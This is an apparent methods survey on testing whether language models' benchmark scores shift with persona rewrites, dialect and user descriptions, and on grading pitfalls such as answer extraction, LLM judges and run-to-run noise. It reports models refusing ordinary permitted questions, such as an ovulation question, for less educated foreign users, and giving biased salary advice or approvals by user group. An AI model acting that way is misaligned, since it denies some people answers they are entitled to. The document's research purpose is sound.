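*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used personas to rewrite benchmark questions on a large scale. (This is a different team from the one that searched benchmarks for flawed questions.) The team chose 100 short descriptions from a public collection, such as "a tour guide in Minnesota", that overlapped as little as possible in wording. They then made 1,200 personas by pairing each description with each of 12 attributes: a native language (Chinese, English or Spanish), a gender or sexual identity (male, female or LGBTQ+), a level of education (less than high school, high school or college) or an age group (teenager, adult or elderly).

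Two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B, then rewrote test material as each persona. The material came from CoQA (short questions about a passage), CosmosQA (multiple-choice questions that need common sense) and DS-1000 (data-science programming tasks). The models were instructed to use their own words, keep the key information, add nothing, stay understandable to English speakers and refuse if they could not do so. The instructions gave no advice on slang or formality, so the models had to infer a style from the persona's description.

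To isolate the effect of style, the team removed rewrites that no longer supported the stored answer. They used a rewrite in Standard American English as the baseline, so that they compared one rewrite with another. Because hard questions were more likely to drop out, they also sorted the original questions into ten groups by the average score of all the tested models and weighted each group by its share of the full benchmark.

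The same two models judged whether each rewritten text still entailed the stored answers, and the filter kept a text if at least 75% of its questions passed. A CoQA passage comes with 10 to 25 questions, so a passage with 20 questions could be kept even if it no longer answered five of them. The threshold matters little for the other two benchmarks, which have at most four questions per text. Truong and colleagues found no meaningful difference when they kept only the questions that passed, which reduces this concern. They report results for Gemma because it accepted fewer rewrites than Qwen. But in a trial with 77 deliberately altered answers, Gemma wrongly accepted 13% and Qwen none.

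They tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families, and compared the best-scoring quarter of personas with the worst-scoring quarter.

| Benchmark | Reported gap, average of ten models | Qwen-3-32B, best to worst quarter | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (similarity to stored answer) | 20 | 0.14 to 0.12 | 0.02 | 14% |
| CosmosQA (accuracy) | 11 | 0.78 to 0.73 | 0.05 | 6% |
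| DS-1000 (accuracy) | 28 | 0.18 to 0.12 | 0.06 | 33% |

The gaps that Truong and colleagues report as percentage points must be relative changes, because a model that scores 18% cannot lose 28 points, and the caption of the chart behind these figures describes them as relative. This affects their suggestion that harder tasks are more sensitive to style, which they base on gaps of 28% on DS-1000 and 11% on CosmosQA. In absolute terms, Qwen-3-32B lost six points on DS-1000 and five on CosmosQA. The relative loss is much larger on DS-1000 mainly because the model started from a much lower score.

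Picking the best and worst personas after seeing the scores produces some gap even if persona has no effect. Agreement between models is a useful check, because chance alone would tend to give different models different best and worst personas. On CoQA, the models largely did badly with the same personas, and the average correlation between models was 0.84. The correlation was 0.44 on DS-1000 and only 0.07 on CosmosQA. Truong and colleagues suggest that each model has its own way of reasoning about everyday situations, but noise would also give a correlation near zero. Running the same models again on the same rewrites would help to separate the two explanations, because random differences would not repeat.

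Fourteen personas scored in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Nine of them had the attribute "less than high school-educated" and four were elderly. The attribute mattered more than the rest of the description. Adding different attributes to a single description changed Llama-3-8B's accuracy on CosmosQA by up to 12 points, while its accuracy varied by 9 points across the 100 descriptions without attributes.

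The reason these personas score badly is less clear. All ten models read the same rewrites, so if a persona's rewrites had lost details, every model would score lower. The CoQA measure could also contribute, because it compares the text of the model's answer with the stored answers, so a longer reply can score lower even if it is correct.

One published failure involves a CoQA passage in which a narrator who can say only "hello" in Chinese decides to learn more words. In the original, "thank you" is "the first one". The rewrite, by one of the worst-scoring personas, says "I started with 'thank you'". When asked for the first phrase the narrator learns, the tested model answered "ni hao", which means "hello". The stored answer, "thank you", follows from both texts, so the rewrite correctly passed the filter. But the question contains the word "first", which appears in the original passage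 but not in the rewrite. The model may have failed because of the informal style or because the rewrite removed this helpful cue.

### Whose style a persona rewrite shows

That rewrite also contains the sentence "The daughter talks English good", which Gemma or Qwen generated to imitate someone with little schooling. Truong and colleagues say that their personas do not represent how real groups write. A low score for the "less than high school-educated" personas therefore shows that models do worse on a certain kind of machine-written text, but it doesn't estimate how well they would serve people who left school early.

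Research on African American English suggests that a model's imitation of a dialect may differ from the way its speakers use it. De Timmerman (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini continue 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. The models used fewer features of the dialect than the speakers did, and their continuations were relatively uniform. Gemini with reasoning switched on was the best at recognising those features but used them least, so a model that can identify a dialect may still be unsuitable for rewriting questions in it. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared text from three models with interviews and tweets by speakers, and found that the models also reproduced stereotypes about African Americans.

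The baseline has a style of its own too. Truong and colleagues measured the reading level of the CoQA texts in US school grades:

| Text | Reading level (school grade) |
|---|---|
| Original | 8.8 |
| Standard American English rewrite | 11.9 |
| Best-scoring personas | 11.5 |
| Worst-scoring personas | 8.1 |

Rewriting the questions in Standard American English raised their reading level by about three grades. The highest-scoring personas produced similar text, while the lowest-scoring ones stayed close to the original level. A score gap between a persona and this baseline therefore reflects both the persona's style and the rewriter's tendency to make standard prose more academic. A tester could separate the two by asking for a standard rewrite at the original reading level and checking that the result matches it.

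### Rewriting by speakers of a dialect

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE, also called African American English) to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The original questions and their rewrites form a set of pairs called ReDial. Speakers with a background in computer science handled the programming tasks. The speakers checked and edited one another's work for naturalness, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that the essential information had survived. GPT-4o then looked for remaining faults. A person reviewed everything it flagged, and faulty rewrites went back to the speakers.

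Thirteen models answered both versions in late 2024. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% on the originals to 52.9% on the AAVE versions, and the drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. All of these models are now several generations old.

| Model | Original | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
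| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9% | 48.0% |

The large drop for GPT-4o comes mostly from the 240 planning questions, where the model has to work out how long a set of overlapping tasks will take. These account for about 113 of its net loss of about 141 correct answers. Its accuracy on them fell from 78% to 31%, but only from 76% to 66% when it was instructed to reason step by step. Perhaps the dialect wording made GPT-4o less likely to work through the schedule before answering. That failure would still affect users, but it is very different from being unable to understand the dialect.

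Lin and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar text fully explained the lower scores on AAVE. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was roughly twice as high for the AAVE versions as for the originals. They then added typing errors to the originals until their perplexity was at least as high as that of the AAVE versions. The two larger models they tested, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium, still did worse on AAVE than on the misspelled originals. Scores also fell when a program inserted known grammatical features of the dialect into the originals. They fell further as the program added more features, but never by as much as with the human rewrites.

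The human versions change more than grammar. For example, a speaker may replace an instruction to "encode" an answer with "wrap it up". This could be natural usage that rules miss, but it is also less specific than the original verb. In another case, GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement instead of an instruction about the function's name. Correct code under the wrong name can fail every automatic test. The original wording might have made the name clearer, in which case the rewrite required more interpretation as well as changing the dialect.

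ReDial has two weaknesses as evidence about dialect. First, it compares each dialect question with the original benchmark text, which some models may have memorised. A second set of human rewrites, in ordinary standard English, would control for this. Second, dialect speakers judged whether the questions sounded natural, but Lin and colleagues report no test of whether speakers find the two versions equally easy to solve.

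### Converting MMLU with a language model

For *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert questions into African American English because they wanted a faster method than hiring writers. Their prompt gave the model rules and examples for 11 grammatical features of the dialect and excluded phonetic spellings such as "dat" for "that". They converted 2,850 questions from all 57 MMLU subjects and 1,333 logical reasoning questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Seven models answered the original and converted versions.

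Accuracy fell in every subject area for every model. The averages below come from the published scores.

| Questions | Standard English | African American English | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 64.4% | 57.1% | 7.3 |
| Social science | 70.5% | 59.4% | 11.0 |
| Humanities | 65.7% | 55.4% | 10.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 47.0% | 43.2% | 3.8 |

The paper reports a 15.5% drop for social science, which is a relative change. The drop is largest where questions depend most on exact terms, such as the one about Maslow's theory, so some of it may come from the converter replacing those terms.

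Zhou and colleagues checked the converted text. Speakers of the dialect preferred it to an earlier converter's output in 74% to 79% of comparisons, and rated its realism at 8.0 out of 10, against 7.6 for the earlier converter. But they judged sentences that GPT-4 had written for this check, not exam questions. To check the benchmark itself, the team converted the questions back into standard English and reported 93.7% semantic equivalence. If this means that conversion damaged 6.3% of the questions, faulty questions could explain at most about six of the 11 points lost in social science.

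An experiment with added instructions gives better evidence that damage to the questions doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as an expert teacher, consider the cultural context and recognise the dialect. Its MMLU score rose from 71.8% to 78.8% on the dialect versions, but only from 82.5% to 83.6% on the standard ones. The gap shrank from 10.7 points to 4.8 without any change to the questions. Instructions cannot restore a condition that the converter deleted, so at least part of the gap must have come from how GPT-4 handled questions that still contained the information it needed. The dialect versions may still have been harder to follow, and the instructions may have compensated for that.

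Neither study gives a general estimate of how much scores drop when a user writes in African American English. The two used different questions and models, and the converter may put more dialect features into a sentence than a speaker would. Adding features lowered scores in ReDial, so a converter that adds too many could exaggerate the drop.

### Adding a persona without touching the question

If a test adds text saying who is asking but leaves the question's wording unchanged, the question keeps all its numbers, terms and conditions. The stored answer remains correct, the question requires the same arithmetic or knowledge, and a model that has memorised the wording still receives it. Apart from chance and grading errors, any drop in score must therefore come from the added text.

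A statement about who is asking makes the prompt longer, and it may distract the model or contain information that properly affects the answer, as a patient's age does in a medical question. It may also lead the model to change how it answers. A tester therefore needs two prompts for comparison, one with a neutral statement of similar length and one with no statement.

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, used three tasks, and the results depended heavily on the task. In the first, they gave four models 1,800 questions from 18 MMLU subjects, with system prompts such as "You are a female." They compared personas within three groups (sex, ethnicity and type of migrant), separately for each model and subject. Of 720 comparisons, 5 were statistically significant, and only 2 remained so after correction for multiple testing. The differences were small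 and followed no pattern.

This is good evidence against large effects, but each comparison covered just 100 questions. The significance test counts only questions that one persona gets right and the other gets wrong. In its exact form, it needs at least six such questions, all favouring the same persona, to reach the usual 5% threshold, so it would nearly always miss a consistent loss of two points per subject. Pooling all 1,800 questions would make such a loss easier to detect.

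In the second task, the persona described a user who had answered an MMLU question and asked whether the answer was right. The models showed a clearer pattern than in the first task, approving women's answers more often wherever the difference between male and female users was significant, including when the answers were wrong. An overall accuracy score could hide this difference. If half the answers are right and a model approves an extra 5% of both the right and the wrong ones, it gains as many correct verdicts as it loses, so its accuracy stays the same.

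In the third task, the models advised a described job applicant on what salary to ask for at the start of a negotiation. They did this 30 times for each combination of persona, field and seniority, and 111 of 400 comparisons between personas (28%) showed significant differences. In a more extreme test, a male Asian expatriate got significantly higher recommendations than a female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 cases. These differences could have real consequences, but they are not losses of accuracy, because the question has no stored correct answer. Sorokovikova and colleagues conclude that economic advice reveals bias better than knowledge tests do. However, their experiments do not fully isolate the effect of the task, because the persona was assigned to the model in the MMLU test and to the user in the other two.

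In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested user personas on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which have right and wrong answers. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B that they were assisting a developer, and described that person's nationality, gender and experience. Across 18 personas, Gemini's accuracy was on average 1.54 points lower than with a neutral prompt. GPT-OSS improved with every persona, by between 3.4% and 5.7%.

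Every description helped GPT-OSS, which prejudice against particular groups can't explain. A more likely cause is something all the descriptions share, such as the extra context or the statement that the model was assisting a developer. For questions about unequal treatment, comparing personas with each other is more informative than comparing a persona with no persona. Here, the differences between personas were smaller than the gain they shared.

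The way a prompt conveys the persona also matters. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) used about 10.5 million responses from seven models to compare six cues: a name or an explicit description, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and an earlier conversation written by either a person or a language model. Average results were similar across cues, but the differences between groups varied, and explicit descriptions produced more bias than subtler cues.

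In one example, Gemma-3-27B answered "yes" to a health question when it had no information about the user. When users stated their gender, it answered "no" for women, men and non-binary people. When it saw only a name, it answered "yes" for the male name but "no" for the female and unisex ones. When the cue was an earlier conversation, it answered "yes" for all three groups. A study that used only one of these cues could have found either no difference between the groups or a clear one, depending on the cue. Real users rarely state their demographic group before asking a question, so results from explicit statements may not carry over to ordinary use.

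### Refusals and wrong answers

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions preceded by short biographies of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and SciQ, which covers school science. The researchers recorded both wrong answers and refusals to answer, neither of which earns credit.

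In one experiment the biographies came in pairs that were nearly identical except for the level of education. The SciQ scores were:

| User described | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| US, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| US, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iran, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

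Claude's accuracy was 25 points lower when the user was described as a less educated Iranian than as a more educated one, while GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Comparing these scores with scores from prompts that have no biography can mislead. Llama's accuracy fell 21 points from its no-biography score when the user was a highly educated American, and fell less when the user was a less educated American, so much of its drop seems to come from having any biography in the prompt.

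These scores count a refusal as a failure to answer correctly. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% when there was no biography. The rates for GPT-4 and Llama did not rise. Suppose a model's results go from 90% correct, 4% refused and 6% wrong to 80% correct, 11% refused and 9% wrong. Seven of the ten points lost are refusals and three are wrong answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues average each user type's refusal rate over both question sets, so the 25-point gap can't be split this way.

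A user who gets a refusal knows they have no answer and can look elsewhere, but a user who gets a wrong answer may not notice. A model may also refuse a question it can answer correctly. For example, Claude declined to tell a less educated Russian user when ovulation usually occurs, but answered the same question correctly for others. A tester should report correct, wrong and refused answers separately for each persona, and count empty or unreadable replies as a fourth category.

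Some of Claude's replies suggest another explanation, which is that it may have treated the user's biography as a persona to adopt. One biography was a first-person introduction by Jimmy from a small town in Texas, who says he "didn't get much schoolin'". Asked a biology question, Claude replied in a similar voice that it had never heard of such terms and that its own schooling had been practical. The researchers had meant the biography to describe the person asking, but they placed it directly before the question without identifying whose it was.

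Several of the other biographies were also in non-standard English, so the style of the prompt changed even though the question stayed the same. The matched pairs largely avoid this problem, which makes them better evidence about education than the comparison between Jimmy and a Harvard neuroscientist.

### Roles that tell a model to know less

The confusion matters because when a model is playing someone with little schooling, a wrong answer may be accurate role-play and therefore weak evidence of what the model knows. Keeping the question fixed does not solve this problem, because the instruction has changed what counts as a good response.

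Expert roles avoid this problem, since the model is told to know more, but they can still lower accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, studied six open-weight models. MMLU accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a minimal expert role and 66.3% with a long one. The researchers hypothesise that the role draws the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Accuracy fell further with the longer role, so prompt length may be part of the cause. Roles also had benefits. A "safety monitor" persona, for example, raised the share of harmful requests refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

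Giving a model a role may change the presentation of its open-ended answers more than their content. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers from 1 to 5. A simple expert role raised the average score for depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. A single quality score would have combined these changes and shown almost no effect.

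Stronger models may be less sensitive to personas on factual questions. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares accuracy under ten personas with accuracy under none. Frontier models differed by at most 0.8 points across personas. Smaller models' accuracy changed much more, and in both directions. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points on average, while AfriqueQwen 14B lost about five or six points under every persona, from a baseline of 93.2%. GPT-OSS 20B lost 8.5 points, but it also returned many empty responses, so some of that loss may not reflect gaps in knowledge. The 0.8-point figure is reassuring for this task, but it does not cover refusals on sensitive topics or advice that has no single right answer.

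### Combining dialect text with a persona statement

A drop in score on dialect text may come from unfamiliar wording or from assumptions about the speaker. Weeber and colleagues cite a parallel study in which dialect and explicit descriptions affected responses more than names or conversation histories did.

A tester can get some way towards separating the two causes by combining dialect text with a persona statement on the same items:

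| | Neutral statement about the user | Statement that the user speaks the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text | A | B |
| Dialect text | C | D |

The difference between A and B shows how the model responds to the stated identity when the question is in standard English. The difference between A and C shows the effect of the dialect text, including whatever the model infers from it about the user. If B is as high as A but C is much lower, the stated identity alone does no harm and the wording is the more likely cause. This is not certain, because Weeber and colleagues found that a model may react differently to a cue in the writing than to an explicit statement. If B is lower than A, something in the statement has reduced the score, since the question is unchanged. Both statements should be in standard English, be about the same length, and make clear that they describe the user, not the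 model.

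## Running and grading the versions without creating false differences

Running a model and grading its replies can each make scores differ between two versions that the model handles equally well. A model whose output is partly random can score differently on two runs of the same text, and a grader may recognise a correct answer in one format but miss it in another.

### How a reply becomes a mark

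For multiple-choice questions, a tester can give the model the question followed by a prefix such as "Answer:" and count the most probable answer letter as the model's answer. This method depends heavily on the template. If the template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B", the natural next word is "I", so all the letters have low probabilities, and the most probable one may not be the option the model would go on to choose. The method also doesn't suit reasoning models, which need to write out their reasoning before they answer.

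A second method is to let the model write a reply and have a program search it for a pattern such as "Answer: C". Suppose the water-tank question has four options and the correct one is C, 16 minutes. The original template asks for the letter on the last line, and the model ends its reply with "Answer: C". A new template leaves out that instruction, and the model writes: "240 ÷ 15 = 16, so the pump takes 16 minutes, which is option C. Option B, 12 minutes, would need a faster pump." This reply is also correct, but whether it is marked correct depends on the pattern the program searches for.

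| Grading rule | Answer found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Letter after "Answer:" | None | Wrong |
| Last capital letter standing alone | B | Wrong |
| First letter after "option" | C | Right |
| Language model compares the reply with the stored answer | C, 16 minutes | Right |

The effect can be very large. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied different extraction rules to the output of five open reasoning models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% under the strictest rule, 68.4% under a rule that accepted more phrasings, and 72.1% under the rule built into a popular evaluation program. Under the strictest rule, it scored slightly lower than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The researchers then gave each model its own reasoning back, followed by "Answer:", and graded the short answer it produced. Qwen3-32B rose to 77.0% and ranked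 first.

Patterns also fail more often for some models and conditions than for others. In *ABCD* (2026), the main pattern matched over 95% of outputs from most models but only 70% to 80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), the program could not extract an option from 1.5% of 345,600 multiple-choice replies. The share ranged from 0.9% to 2.3% across question languages. These replies counted as wrong, which alone could create a gap of up to 1.4 points between two languages.

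Mathematical answers can be checked symbolically. In *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), Math-Verify standardizes the extracted answer and SymPy then parses it, so a checker can treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), such rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In an example from *TinyV* (2025), a checker rejects a correct interval because it ends in "∞" and the stored answer has "+∞".

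The most flexible grader is a *judge*, a language model that reads the question and decides whether the reply matches the stored answer. But a bad judge can be worse than a bad pattern. Jo and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge its own answers to trivia questions. In a sample of 100, it rejected 43 of the 51 answers that people considered correct. Another model, R1-Llama-8B, accepted 64 of 70 wrong answers. A judge that gives nearly every reply the same verdict will give every version nearly the same score, so the tested model will look insensitive to wording even if it isn't.

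For multiple-choice questions, a safer option is to use a language model only to find the chosen letter and let a program compare it with the stored correct letter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) does this with GPT-4o-mini and uses pattern matching if that model returns nothing usable.

A program also has to read the judge's verdict, and it can misread it. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program looked for the word "CORRECT" and found it inside "INCORRECT", so it counted every rejection as an acceptance. The researchers noticed the mistake because the totals left no room for wrong answers they had already read. They had saved the replies, so they only had to grade them again.

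### How much sensitivity remains under better grading

*Flaw or Artifact?*, by Hua and colleagues, provides the main evidence that grading explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. It tested seven models, including Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-mini, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and requested answer format. The study compared conventional grading with grading by an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

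On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when graded by answer probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point when the judge did the grading. The judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across templates on all three multiple-choice benchmarks, but agreement was still only moderate on the harder questions of GPQA Diamond.

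| Benchmark | Mean rank correlation, answer probabilities | Mean rank correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

This comparison changes two things at once, because the judge read written replies while the conventional method used probabilities. It is strong evidence against comparing answer probabilities across templates, but it doesn't show how many correct written answers pattern matching would miss. Jo and colleagues' results are better evidence on that. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where both graders read written solutions, symbolic checking and the judge gave equally consistent rankings (0.96 for each), so careful rules can work as well as a judge.

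Grading with the judge reduced Llama-2-7B's standard deviation across templates from 0.14 to 0.02, so some of the large effects that Sclar and colleagues found in other Llama-2 models in 2023 may have come from grading.

But Hua and colleagues kept the text of each question the same, so they did not test whether models are sensitive to how questions are worded. Their templates for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, mostly just add an opening line such as "Channel your inner detective". A model could be robust to all of these templates and still do worse on a paraphrase or a question in dialect.

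Individual answers also changed more than the averages suggest. For each benchmark, three people marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% for GPQA Diamond. More than a quarter of the questions were therefore answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, although Hua and colleagues take the result as evidence of robustness. A model's score stays the same if a new template makes it fail ten questions it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail. Some of the changes Hua and colleagues found may be ordinary variation between runs, since they report no repeated runs of the same template.

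### Judges are sensitive to wording too

Replacing patterns with a judge adds another prompt, and its wording can also affect the grades. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) raise this problem in *JudgeSense*, in direct reply to Hua and colleagues. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" became "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated an instruction unchanged to measure how often a judge's verdict changed without any rewording. Subtracting that rate from the rate of disagreement between the two wordings gives the effect of rewording.

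| What the judge decides | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Which of two responses is better | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 points |

Only the first two losses were reliably larger than two points once the analysis allowed for similarities between judges from the same company. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. That loss fell to 7.4 points when the researchers merged the ratings into high and low.

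These judges had no stored answer to consult, so their task was harder than checking a reply against an answer key. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) includes a task closer to benchmark grading, in which five judges rated from 1 to 5 how well a reply matched the stored answer, using five wordings of the same instructions. Agreement between wordings averaged a kappa of 0.47, compared with 0.89 when a separate test repeated prompts unchanged. Agreement varied greatly between judge models, with a kappa of 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B and only 0.20 for Qwen3-VL. The tested models' rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between judge prompts on questions from SQuAD v2, but never changed on one dialogue task.

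Two smaller studies also found that the wording of a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two judges repeatedly chose between two good responses, and rewording their instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The responses were deliberately close in quality, so the rate would probably be lower for plainly right and wrong answers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) added typos, line breaks and synonyms to rating instructions. None of its seven judges was consistent on every criterion, though more detailed instructions generally helped.

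A judge that is sensitive to its instructions doesn't necessarily create a false difference between versions, because the tester uses the same instructions for all of them. The problem arises if the judge makes more mistakes on one version than on another. Let p be a model's true accuracy, s the share of correct replies that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong replies it accepts. Then

observed accuracy = s × p + f × (1 − p)

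If the judge accepts the same share of correct replies (s) and the same share of wrong replies (f) on both versions, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (s − f). With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a true gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.6. Suppose instead that the model is right 84% of the time on both versions and f is still 0.05, but the judge accepts 95% of correct replies to standard questions and only 90% of those to dialect questions, perhaps because the latter are less formal. The observed scores are then 80.6% and 76.4%, and the judge has caused the entire 4.2-point drop.

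The judge's overall rate of agreement with people would hide differences between versions, so the tester needs to check the judge separately on each one. The tester should also show the judge the original question even when the model answered a reworded one, as long as both have the same reference answer. The rewording then can't affect the verdict directly, although the style of the reply still can.

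### Repeated runs and the unchanged original

Scores vary randomly between runs even when grading is perfect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this *prediction noise* and distinguishes it from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Running each question several times reduces prediction noise. Using more questions reduces data noise, and comparing two sets of results question by question can also reduce it.

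Many testers try to remove prediction noise by setting the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. The model should then always pick the most probable word. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models do not accept this setting. Even with models that do, answers can still vary with the provider's hardware and how the provider groups requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation on several kinds of hardware and found it negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 but substantial for those between 0.2 and 0.8, so borderline answers are the most likely to change.

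Studies disagree on how much setting the temperature to zero reduces variation between runs. When Yagubyan lowered the two judges' temperature from the default to zero, the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's usual one fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) found that scores for several prompting methods varied about as much at zero as at 0.7. Some of these methods involve many steps, so an early difference has more chances to affect the result. *ReasonBENCH* also reports 30 runs of each of 12 models on each of six tasks. On one task, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so a single run of each would have put them in the wrong order about one time in eight.

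Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, and a model has an even chance of answering 100 of them correctly and always gives the same answer to the rest. The standard deviation of its score from run to run is √(100 × 0.25)/500, or 1 percentage point. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is 1.4 points, so two runs of identical prompts will differ by more than 2.8 points about one time in twenty. On average, 50 items will be right in one run and wrong in the other. Averaging five runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.6 points.

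The tester should run the unchanged original again as if it were another version, because marks can change between runs even when the wording doesn't. If 50 marks change between two runs of the original and 55 change between the original and a paraphrase, nearly all the changes would probably have happened without the paraphrase. A tester who ran the original only once would attribute all 55 to the wording.

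The baseline needs the same settings as the comparison, and it must not be too noisy. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku through agent software instead of calling it directly, its self-agreement on identical factual prompts fell from 100% to 91%, and the measured effect of rewording fell from 4.4 points to 1.0. The model only appeared more robust, because its answers to identical prompts already varied so much that rewording could add little. They therefore do not interpret results where a judge's self-agreement is below 90%. Noise also makes the gap between two average scores less certain, but it doesn't systematically shrink that gap.

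A judge can change its verdict when it grades the same responses again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times on the same pairs of responses, with the judge versions fixed, and found average flip rates from 2.9% to 7.6%. Grading the same saved responses twice shows how much of the variation comes from the judge and how much from the tested model.

### Fixed settings and missing answers

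Everything except the version should stay the same, including the model release, interface, temperature, reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before answering), token limit and order of the options. If the tester shuffles the options, each version of an item needs the same set of shuffles.

The same token limit can still affect versions differently. If an unfamiliar wording makes a model reason for longer, more of its replies will reach the limit before giving an answer. Jo and colleagues found that with a limit of 4,096 tokens, between 2.8% and 6.8% of replies stopped mid-reasoning, depending on the model. For one model, even the best extraction rule found no answer in 55% of these unfinished replies. The limit should be high enough that very few replies reach it in any version.

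Some answers will be missing whatever the settings, and studies handle them differently. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* marks them wrong, *ABCD* substitutes a random option, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* excluded an item whose verdicts its program could never read. Suppose a model scores 84% on the original, and a new wording makes 5% of its replies unreadable, all of which are correct. Marking them wrong lowers the score by 5 points, and substituting a random option out of four lowers it by about 3.75. Excluding them lowers it by less than one point, but the two versions then no longer cover the same items.

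As in persona tests, the tester should count refusals, unreadable replies, timeouts and replies cut off at the length limit separately before deciding how to score them. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' relevance task, Claude Sonnet refused about 25% of requests and gave unreadable output for another 22%. A better extraction program might recover answers from some of the unreadable output, but not from the refusals. A timeout may be only a connection fault, so the tester should retry the request. If one version still times out more often, its wording may be making the model reason for longer.

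### A run sheet

1. Fix the model release, interface, temperature and reasoning effort. Try a small sample of every version and set a token limit that almost no reply reaches.
2. Use the same template, option labels and option order for every version, unless one of these is the subject of the test.
3. Plan the same number of runs for each version, for example five, and a second set of five for the unchanged original. Send all the requests in random order, so that a change on the provider's side doesn't affect only one version.
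4. Save every reply in full, with its length and the reason it ended. Retry timeouts a fixed number of times and record those that remain.
5. Count refusals, timeouts, cut-off replies and unreadable replies for each version before grading the rest.
6. Use symbolic checking for mathematics and letter extraction for multiple-choice questions. Keep the judge for open-ended answers, give it the stored answer and the original question, and don't tell it which version the model received.
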